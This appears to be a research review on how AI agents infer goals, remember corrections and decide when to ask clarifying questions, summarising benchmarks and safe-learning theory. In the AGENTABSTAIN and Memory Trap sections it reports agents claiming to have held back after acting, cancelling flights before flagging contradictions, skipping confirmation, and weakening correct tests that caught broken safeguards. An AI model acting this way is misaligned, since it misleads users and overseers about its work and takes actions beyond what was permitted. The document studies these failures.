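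### Learning a partner's habits

People also show what they want through their actions. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained a software assistant together with a software partner in a small grid world. Only the partner knew which of two kinds of object to collect, and both agents received the same reward. Neither could send messages, so the assistant had to learn which kind to collect from the partner's movements.

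In one version, the assistant and its partner developed a form of question and answer that nobody had programmed. The assistant moved into the partner's view. The partner then walked until it saw the object, and took another step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. In another version, every move by the partner reduced the reward. The partner learned to do very little, and the assistant did nearly all the collecting once it had worked out the target. The partner's effort fell only because the two had practised together over a very large number of games.

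When ten people took the partner's place in a game about collecting fruit, they averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone. The original software partners scored 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games, people did as well as the software partners. The assistant could work with people, but it had learned to interpret the habits of one particular partner, and people's movements sometimes meant something else. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

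### Goals that change during a conversation

ILIAD and the mushroom model both assume that people know what they want before they speak. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Assistance games usually give the person one fixed goal from a known list. In the paper's version, the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for twelve, and then rule out dairy when the agent asks.

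GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue") uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each round of conversation, remove those that no longer fit, and rank the rest. In one version of the ranking, the model compares the sets two at a time. The more likely set gets two wins and the less likely set gets two losses. In a tie, both sets get one win if they seem likely or one loss if they seem unlikely. The agent acts on sets that win often enough and with little enough uncertainty, and it may ask about the others.

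In a small test with 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison found the right answer every time when it was among the candidates, while asking a model directly for the best candidate or for probabilities found it 56 to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about as often as answering from the full question. Agents that calculate the value of a question have the same weakness, since they can't consider an interpretation they haven't generated.

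In grocery shopping, simulated housework and programming, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that relied on the conversation or a summary of it. But picking the best of several versions after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is, and language models did most of the scoring. GOOD also scored much higher on interpretability, although that measure explicitly penalised agents that didn't display their goals.

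*Humility by Design*, a profile by the project's funder, Schmidt Sciences, presents GOOD as a safety measure that could keep an assistant from paying a fraudulent invoice or emailing sensitive information. A user who can see the list of goals could correct it before the agent acts. But the GOOD paper didn't test whether users would notice a wrong goal in time, and its shoppers and programmers were simulated. GOOD also works only within the current conversation.

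### Remembering what people said

Language-model agents can store a correction as text and reread it before the next task, without any change to the model. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, describes systems from as early as 2022 that saved users' clarifications and corrections and applied them to similar requests.

Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) measured whether this saves people effort in *MultiSessionCollab*. Each of 100 simulated users worked with an agent on 20 problems, one per session, and had three preferences about how the agent should communicate, such as ending with the key points. After each session, the agent wrote notes on what it had learned, and it reread them at the start of the next. They measured effort by counting how often a user had to enforce a preference.

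Memory reduced users' effort and shortened conversations, with the largest improvements in the early sessions. But memory helped only if the notes were good. One small model solved slightly fewer problems with memory than without it, until the researchers trained it to write notes that covered everything the user had corrected. In a study with 19 real people over three sessions, participants found agents with memory more personal and proactive, but noticed that the agents had trouble carrying preferences from one kind of task to another.

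An AI agent can remember a correction and still not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took recurring corrections from one person's two months of work with coding agents and tested whether six models followed them in later tasks. With no reminder, the models followed 31.6% of the corrections that applied. They followed 42.5% with Mem0, a memory system that retrieves relevant notes, and 55.0% when shown all the corrections. Some agents repeated a correction in their plan and then violated it.

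TellOnce turns each correction into a rule with conditions and exceptions and, where possible, a check that runs while the agent works. In the same test, rules with checks raised compliance to 70.1%. The researchers then tested the full system with simulated users who corrected the agent during practice tasks and stayed silent afterwards. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol still broke at least one preference in 39.2% of rounds, compared with 81.5% for the best rival memory system and 100% with no memory. Task scores barely changed. Feedback about the work itself also raised the quality of the same model's first attempts at later coding tasks from 37.0 to 38.6.

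These results support Nguyen's claim that an ordinary user can teach an agent something personal in a sentence. One correction can now do what took ADEL's agents many thousands of descriptions, largely because the models already understand the words. The results give weaker support to the claim that the user won't have to repeat herself. Most of the feedback came from simulated users. The exceptions were the 19 participants and the one person whose corrections Zhou and colleagues used in their compliance test. The results also provide little evidence about ILIAD's particular idea, because the users mostly told agents what to do differently rather than describing what the agents had done.

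An agent can also apply a correction too widely. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared six frontier models, including Claude models and GPT-5.6, with and without memory. After users asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents also skipped confirmation and verification in simulated high-stakes tasks, some unrelated to coding. Notes from conversations in which users had sought emotional support led agents to judge mathematical work too generously. After agents had legitimately repaired out-of-date software tests, their notes led them to weaken correct tests that were catching broken safeguards.

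Sumers and colleagues saw this mistake in their simulations, where a listener treated advice about one patch as advice about all of them. The user had a short horizon and the agent assumed a long one. Nobody had lied or spoken carelessly, so describing the chore better would have helped only if the user had also said where the permission ended.

Some memory systems try to record those limits. *MindMemOS* (2026) keeps corrections that matter only to the current task out of long-term storage, and stores others with the conditions under which they apply. TellOnce leaves a rule inactive if its scope is unclear. This is safe when the rule lets the agent skip confirmation, but risky when the rule prohibits something. An agent could instead ask whether "don't check with me" applies only to today's chore. The user can answer in a few seconds, and the answer could matter for months.

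## Whether today's agents ask when they should, and how they are trained to

An agent needs only one sentence to ask where a permission ends. Measuring how often agents ask such questions unprompted is harder, because a test can reward asking about everything if every task lacks some fact, or never asking if no task does. A fair test therefore needs tasks with missing information, matched tasks with nothing missing, and a penalty for needless questions.

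### Coding agents that can ask a person

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests agents on tasks with missing information and penalizes irrelevant questions. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each of its 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a language model that stands in for a person. This model supplies the missing fact if a question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model usually passed it when given all the facts.

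Asking everything at the start doesn't work, because agents find most gaps only while doing the task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps when it could read a database task but not inspect the database, and 61% when it could do both.

A score called Ask-F1 supplies the penalty. If P is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and R is the share of the gaps it asks about, then

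Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that finds four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its F1 score is 14.5%.

The table gives results from the April 2026 evaluation. The pass rates are the percentage of tasks that each model completed within three attempts.

| Model | Databases: all facts given | Databases: must ask | Gaps asked about | Programming: all facts given | Programming: must ask | Gaps asked about |
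|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

The follow-up paper *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) reports an overall pass rate of 80 to 90% when agents have full information and around 30% at best when they have to ask.

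These pass rates understate how well the agents ask questions, because an agent passes only if it closes every gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. The share of gaps that agents ask about is a better measure, but it is also low, especially in programming.

The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong beliefs. Gemini asked many broad questions about databases, but only 36% of its questions targeted a gap. Claude noticed more gaps but often did nothing about them. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

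An agent can fail to notice that information is missing, or it can notice and still not ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes the second problem in ordinary question answering, where models recognised ambiguous questions but rarely asked what the user meant. Claude models asked the most, but even they asked less when the researchers supplied background passages, apparently because having some relevant text made the question seem settled.

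### What instructions can change

The April evaluation ran every model in the same research software. Trinh and colleagues tested whether commercial coding agents do better, since each comes with its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenCode with GLM 5.1.

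All the agents except OpenCode have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but they hardly used it. In some cases the harness discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code. With its default settings, Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%.

The researchers then added detailed guidance on asking and a second question tool alongside the built-in one. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Blunt orders, such as "MUST ask" and a warning that it would fail if it didn't, raised Codex's average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. The same orders had much less effect on Claude Code, which improved more when the researchers forbade it to infer answers from the existing code, its usual reason for not asking.

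New instructions can't have made GPT-5.5 better at programming, so a sevenfold rise suggests that it could already recognise many of the gaps. Part of what the April paper calls poor judgement may be a default habit of not interrupting. But every task in the test has gaps, so an instruction to ask is also a strong hint that something is missing. The follow-up reports no results for the same instructions on complete tasks, where they might produce many needless questions.

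Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. Scale Labs' current leaderboard lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. In April, no model had a pass rate above 39.3% when it had to ask, or an Ask-F1 above 57.5%. However, 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks are public, and developers can now train their models on similar ones.

### The same task with and without a reason to stop

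*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the matched tasks that HiL-Bench lacks, in 263 pairs. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version contains a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a contradiction in the request or a tool that fails, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and choosing randomly between acting and abstaining can't score above 25%.

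Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models got 80.6% of the "act" versions right but only 59.1% of the other versions. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

Pass rates varied widely with the kind of problem. On average, models passed 67% of the pairs when they lacked a suitable tool, about 51% when the request left out a detail, 39% when it was ambiguous, and 28% when pieces of evidence conflicted. Agents seem to notice more readily when they can't do something than when they don't know something.

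These scores don't show how well agents ask, however, because an agent gets the same credit for refusing as for asking. An agent passes even if it gives up on a booking it could have completed by asking one question about the date.

Liu and colleagues also classified the runs in which the agent should have held back. In 19.7% of them, the agent went ahead. In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't explain that there was a problem, so the user had nothing to respond to. In another 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back. When a user asked to cancel a flight and gave contradictory instructions for rebooking, seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction.

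For problems that emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already given the agent the relevant evidence. Models were also no more careful when a task would change something, such as sending an email. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when the task only called for a report.

Better models won't necessarily close this gap by themselves. A model that completed the "act" version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the paired version that called for it. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more often, while GPT-5 and newer DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at holding back.

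### Longer conversations

Agents often need to ask more than one question, so it also matters whether they keep asking until they know what they need. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *ClarifyMT-Bench* on 6,120 simulated conversations of two or three turns, each beginning with an ambiguous request. At every turn the model had to either ask a question or answer the request. They conclude that models tend to answer too soon, and increasingly so as a conversation goes on. The clearest example is a small Qwen model, which chose correctly 87% of the time on the first turn, 51% on the second and 21% on the third.

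The trend is less uniform than that conclusion suggests. Every model did worse on the second turn than on the first, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 then improved on the third. The turns also aren't quite comparable, because only conversations with users who had been vague, off-topic, contradictory or wrong continued to a third turn.

Models could also ask too much. Some simulated users refused to explain further, and the model should have answered them as best it could. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly with these users 14.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 35.6% of the time. The Qwen model that did badly on the third turn did best here, at 72.9%, because it tended to answer regardless of what the user said.

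*AbductionBench* (2026) tested more recent models on gathering evidence before settling on an explanation. Over an episode, the share of relevant steps fell from 52% to 25% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of the decline is because the hard cases last longest and so make up most of the later steps.

Continuing to ask questions can still help. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) used puzzles in which the model needed several facts together, and the number of turns predicted success more strongly as the number of missing facts grew. Models that started with a wrong question but kept looking for relevant facts got enough information almost as often as those that started well. When one fact depended on another, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even if the model eventually learned everything.

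### When more questions make things worse

One easy response is to tell agents to ask whenever they are in doubt. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-5.4 with no special instructions to GPT-5.4 told to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity. The questions came from AmbigQA (general knowledge), Ambrosia (databases) and nvBench 2.0 (charts).

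| Dataset | Accuracy, no special instructions | Accuracy, told to ask | Turns, no special instructions | Turns, told to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 63.5% | 59.8% | 1.90 | 4.20 |
| Ambrosia | 66.2% | 61.7% | 1.84 | 3.33 |
| nvBench 2.0 | 69.5% | 70.1% | 1.83 | 2.30 |

On AmbigQA, heavy questioning reduced wrong assumptions per conversation from 0.81 to 0.28. But the model also repeated itself more, 1.83 times per conversation instead of 0.12, and asked more irrelevant questions. On charts, where it rarely repeated itself, the extra questions did not hurt accuracy but brought no clear gain.

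The design of the test favours guessing, though. When the model guesses wrong, the simulated user says which preference the answer violated, and the model tries again. A wrong guess takes up one turn and gives the model the information it was missing. This is fairly realistic for someone who asks for a chart and can look at it and say what is wrong, but not for someone whose agent has emailed the wrong client, because feedback can't undo the mistake.

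Dutta and colleagues also wrote more careful instructions, based on a study of 600 of the model's conversations, that told it when to ask and how precise to be. With these instructions, the share of conversations with no wrong assumption, repeated question or irrelevant question rose from 32% to 39% on AmbigQA, from 36% to 45% on Ambrosia and from 20% to 32% on nvBench 2.0. Most conversations still contained at least one of these faults. Accuracy changed little, and the average conversation still took about two turns.

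An agent can ask too little and too much in the same conversation. In a simulated shopping task in *Beyond expert users* (2026), GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, but 20% of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly. Asking more often isn't reliably associated with success either. Gulati and colleagues found that when models were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and succeeded in 3%, while Claude asked far less and succeeded in 11%. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that asking lowered the success rate.

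*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 74 web browser tasks, such as finding information or sending a message. A language model played the user and rephrased each task in the words of, for example, a retired person or a busy manager. The agent could ask up to five questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rephrased ones.

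The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of them concerned a requirement that the user had left out. When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its score on the rephrased requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On original instructions that called for an action, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Part of that second drop may come from the agent following new constraints that the simulated user added when answering, because the scoring still followed the original instruction.

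Missing information wasn't the main problem in these tasks. In 60% of the cases where rephrasing lowered the score, the agent had acted on what the user asked for but still got something wrong. Only 17% were due solely to requirements the user never mentioned (23% for the older personas and 6% for the experts). HARI's robot had the same difficulty in unfamiliar houses.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

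Suppose a request has two equally likely readings and training scores only the finished answer. A model that guesses gets full marks half the time, while one that asks gets nothing if nobody is there to answer, so the model learns to guess.

Adding a simulated user helps less than one might expect, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, and if the model rarely asks, there are few questions to reward. If the model words an early question badly or misuses the answer, it does no better than if it had guessed.

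*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) adds two rewards to deal with this. Its method, CIGAsk, trains small Qwen2.5 models to answer questions about tables and texts, while GPT-4o plays a user who knows the question's intended meaning. The models first imitate about 1,300 example conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for how closely their final answer matches the correct one, for asking when the request is ambiguous, and for getting a useful reply.

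The reward for deciding whether to ask relies on labels that mark each training request as ambiguous or clear:

| Request | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If the probability that a request is ambiguous is p, the model's average reward is 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) if it asks and −0.3p if it doesn't. Considered alone, this reward makes asking worthwhile when p is above 1/3. The threshold would be 1/2 if the model also earned 0.3 for not asking about a clear request, so leaving that reward out favours asking.

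The other reward concerns what to ask. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is, first with the user's reply in the conversation and then with the reply removed. The credit for the question is

log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

The training program limits this number to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. Deng and colleagues rewarded questions in a similar way, but measured how much the reply helped predict the user's goal.

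In one example, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been prompted to clarify asked "Could you provide more context?" The user more or less repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked "Which period are you asking about?", was told 2019 and answered correctly. Suppose the frozen copy gave the right figure a probability of 0.3 without the reply. If "2019" raised this to 0.9, the credit for the model's question would be log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply only restated the user's question, the probability would stay at 0.3 and the credit would be zero.

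The copy has to be frozen because otherwise the standard would shift as the model changed. When Li, Wu and Meng let the model being trained score its own questions, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

### What CIGAsk achieved

The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how many words the answer shares with the correct answer.

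| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer, plus credit for useful replies | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer, plus reward for asking when ambiguous | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All of these | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The second row supports the argument about guessing, because a model rewarded only for its answers asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests, even with a cooperative user available. The labels did the most to make the model ask more often, and the credit for useful replies improved its questions. Prompting alone was no substitute for this training. When a prompted version of the same model could choose freely between asking and answering, it asked more often when the request was clear (41%) than when it was ambiguous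 (33%).

Clear requests are much more common than ambiguous ones, so asking on 26% of them leads to many unnecessary questions. Out of 1,000 requests like these, about 160 would be ambiguous and 840 clear. The model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the ambiguous requests and 218 of the clear ones, so three in five of the users it questioned would have already made a clear request.

The paper says that its method transfers across datasets, which mostly means that the method works again when researchers retrain a model on new data. After retraining, the model scored 0.724 on a set of questions about written passages and got 51% of ambiguous general-knowledge questions exactly right. Without retraining, the PACIFIC model asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two other general-knowledge sets and answered about as well as before. This shows that it hadn't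 learned to ask everywhere, but not that it would notice a new kind of ambiguity.

HiL-Bench offers more direct evidence that the skill itself can transfer. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, adding 0.3 to its reward for each question that targeted a gap and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so a question was worth asking if it had more than a one in four chance of targeting a gap. It also rewarded the model at the end for the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 database tasks, the model asked better questions in programming tasks too, and training on programming tasks likewise improved its questions in database tasks, though the gains were smaller than in the kind of task it had practised. The tests used only 30 tasks of each kind, and the same annotators' methods produced the gaps in both.

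Knowing when to stop asking may be the hardest part to teach. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training made models recover much more of what simulated users wanted. But when the trained models chose how many questions to ask, they stopped too early. On average, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when the experimenters set the number of questions based on how many details were missing.

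A model can also ask the right question and then mishandle the answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this the main remaining difficulty on PACIFIC and argues that better decisions about whether to ask won't be enough.

CIGAsk has other limits. It needs someone to label which requests are ambiguous, its simulated user always cooperates, and Li, Wu and Meng tested it only on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Neither CIGAsk nor the HiL-Bench reward accounts for how much harm a wrong guess would do.

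### Giving the search for gaps to a separate agent

Another option besides training is to divide a coding agent's work between agents. A programmer absorbed in a bug may forget that nobody has said what the fix should do, and a colleague looking over her shoulder may notice. In *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), one agent finds its way around the program and edits it, while another reads the record of the work and looks for missing information.

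They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, after removing details from the descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask.

Vaughan (2026), in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, gives further figures from a June revision of the paper. An agent that couldn't ask anyone solved 54.8% of the tasks, and one with the full descriptions solved 70.4%. The pair closed nearly all of this gap, and the single agent closed about two fifths of it. The pair asked questions in 69% of the tasks, about three each time. In the tasks where it didn't ask, it did about as well as the agent that couldn't, so it probably didn't need to. The pair asked mostly in the early and middle stages of the work, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions in the late stages.

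With a different model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked questions in 87% of the tasks, with nearly nine questions per task, and also solved 69.4% of the tasks. So splitting the work doesn't stop an agent from asking too much.

These results look far better than HiL-Bench's, but the tasks are easier to solve by guessing. An agent that couldn't ask still solved more than half of them, while HiL-Bench excludes any task that models could often pass without asking. HiL-Bench also avoids SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems.

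A single model can make a similar separation. Matsnev had the agent rate how unclear the request was before choosing its next action, so that the rating could influence the choice. If it had chosen first, it might have rated the request as clear to justify going ahead. However, the same model still judges its own understanding.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach still misses necessary questions. CONTRA first searches broadly for possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the finished program behaves, which is a rough version of the value-of-information rule. With a limit of five questions, it struck a better balance than competing methods between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones, for agents running on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

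Luo and colleagues went further and divided the decision among several modules. One extracts information, another predicts the type of user, another tracks which details are missing, and a planner decides whether to ask. This raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 71% to 88%. But the researchers simulated six types of user, and the module that classifies users chooses from those same six, whereas real users don't fall into six known types.

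### What OpenAI tells its models about asking

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) discusses the risk that a model misunderstands a task. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. OpenAI wants the model to work out where a wrong guess about what the user wants would matter, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

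The first part of that advice is sensible because it points the model to cases where a different reading would call for a different action. "As appropriate" doesn't specify how likely or how harmful a mistake has to be before the model should interrupt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" in a list of rules from the February 2025 version. An agent that says "I've taken Q1 to mean the fiscal quarter" can keep working until the user objects, but objecting is too late if the files are already gone.

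Such guidance can also conflict with the product's instructions to the model. A model that has learned to ask when appropriate may still be used in a coding tool that discourages questions as soon as the work begins, as Trinh and colleagues found.

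## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

In OpenAI's example of the cluttered desktop, the user can't recover her lost files by explaining what she meant. The value-of-information rule covers such cases if the agent knows how bad the mistake would be. An agent that is still learning often doesn't know, and the usual way to find out is to try the action.

### Heaven or Hell

Theorists judge a learning agent by its regret, the difference between what it earns and what some better policy would have earned. Most algorithms with proven limits on regret eventually try every kind of action. Early mistakes hardly affect the long-run average because the agent has the rest of its time to make up for them.

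*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show how learning by trial and error can fail. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a place where it earns 1 at every later step, the other to a place where it earns 0 forever. Nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, so the agent can only guess. Over a million steps, it loses 999,999 if it guesses wrong, so its average loss from guessing is half that. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing about either action until it has made a choice it can't undo.

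Researchers have mostly avoided the problem of irreversible mistakes. Many reset the agent after each attempt, or assume that it can always return to an earlier state. Others judge the agent only against the best it could still achieve from its current state. By that measure, an agent stuck where every action is equally bad performs perfectly. Designers who know which actions are disastrous can also tell the agent in advance.

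The remaining option is a mentor, a person or expert system that the agent can ask what to do in its current situation. In Heaven or Hell, an agent whose mentor knows the way needs to ask only one question.

### Why an occasional question isn't enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes how much a mentor can help in general. At each step of the model, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the action she would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a robotic vehicle crash. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

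An agent that runs a one-in-a-million risk at each of a million steps has a negligible average risk, but only a 37% chance of reaching the end. Plaut and colleagues therefore set a demanding standard, that total regret should approach zero as runs get longer. They also want the share of steps at which the agent asks a question to approach zero, so that it ends up working mostly on its own.

In general, no agent can achieve both. The proof uses a world in which each situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The line consists of many short sections. In each section, only one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one gives no clue about the next section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

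With 10,000 sections, the wrong action can carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Suppose the agent visits random points for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 of its steps there. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

Asking ten times as many questions wouldn't protect the agent in general, because longer runs allow worlds with more sections. As long as questions become rarer relative to steps, a world can have more sections than the agent asks questions, but fewer than it takes steps. In the worst such world, the chance of a catastrophe approaches 100% as runs get longer. This holds even if the agent knows in advance which points it will visit.

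However, this is a worst case. The proof uses a more complicated world for longer runs, and little that the agent learns in one place applies anywhere else.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The positive result in the same paper requires two conditions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For example, the mentor might refuse any load above a certain weight, and a few answers would narrow down the limit.

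The paper measures learnability partly by VC dimension, the largest number of situations that the policies in a class can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. Weight limits have a VC dimension of 1, because no limit rejects a light load and accepts a heavier one. In the world with sections, a policy can choose freely in each one, so the VC dimension grows with the number of sections. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning if situations arrive with some randomness. If an adversary chooses the situations, the class must meet a stricter condition, which even weight limits do not meet.

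The other condition is local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π is the mentor's policy, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between situations s and s′, and L is a fixed number. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer.

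Both papers use nearly the same algorithm. In the 2025 version, each step goes like this:

1. A default learner, which keeps a weight for each candidate policy, proposes an action. Policies with more weight have more influence on the choice.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action.
3. If even that situation is further away than a set distance ε, the agent asks, does what the mentor does and stores her answer.
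4. Otherwise it follows the proposal. At random moments it also checks with the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with her.

If the learner proposes to leave a 3.1 mm spot alone, the agent looks for a similar spot that the doctor left alone. A similar spot that she decided to remove doesn't count.

The learner limits how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose one number describes each situation, L is 1 and the run has a million steps. The algorithm sets ε to 0.001 and makes about 32,000 random checks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these checks limit the learner to about 32 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so together they add at most about 3%. This total shrinks towards zero as runs get longer.

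### Doing the job as well

An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still get nothing done. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could earn a high reward while avoiding catastrophe in a world that its actions change permanently. The 2025 paper proves that it can, under much the same conditions.

Regret now compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret includes everything it lost by going there.

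The algorithm needs no change. It never observes the risks, so its choices don't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and its guarantee covers every definition that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses this freedom to choose definitions based on where actions lead. It then splits the shortfall in reward into the part from being in worse places than the mentor would have reached and the part from acting worse than she would in those places. A permanent mistake can lose at most the reward of the entire run. The shortfall is therefore at most roughly the total risk times the number of steps, or about 32,000 in the one-dimensional example (roughly 3% of a million steps).

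Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for a world with infinitely many states. Two 2019 results, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and others, covered finite worlds, where an agent with enough time can ask about every state. Kosoy's agent could end up with the best possible reward even if its mentor was mediocre, provided the mentor always acted safely and sometimes chose the best action, but the newer result guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor.

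### How many questions that takes

For a run of T steps in which n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on both the questions and the shortfall grow with

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent is always below 1, so the share of steps with a question approaches zero, though very slowly when n is large. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Exponent | Bound for a million steps | Steps until the bound is 1% of the run |
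|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

At one step per second, a million steps take eleven and a half days. The mentor would get a question about every half-minute in one dimension and about every two seconds in ten.

The full theorem is less favourable than these figures. It multiplies the bound on the shortfall by L(d log T + 1/σ), where d is the VC dimension and σ measures how evenly situations are spread. If L, d and σ are all 1, this factor is about 15, which raises the one-dimensional bound to about 470,000, nearly half the reward available, and the ten-dimensional bound to nearly 8 million. An agent can't lose more than a million in a million steps, so the ten-dimensional bound guarantees nothing for a run of that length. The bound on questions also has a factor, which includes the spread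 of the situations raised to the power n. In ten dimensions, doubling the spread multiplies that term by 1,024.

These are upper limits for the hardest environments the assumptions allow, so an agent in an ordinary workplace might ask far less. The agent in the proof also starts with no knowledge of its environment. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that examples collected beforehand could improve them considerably.

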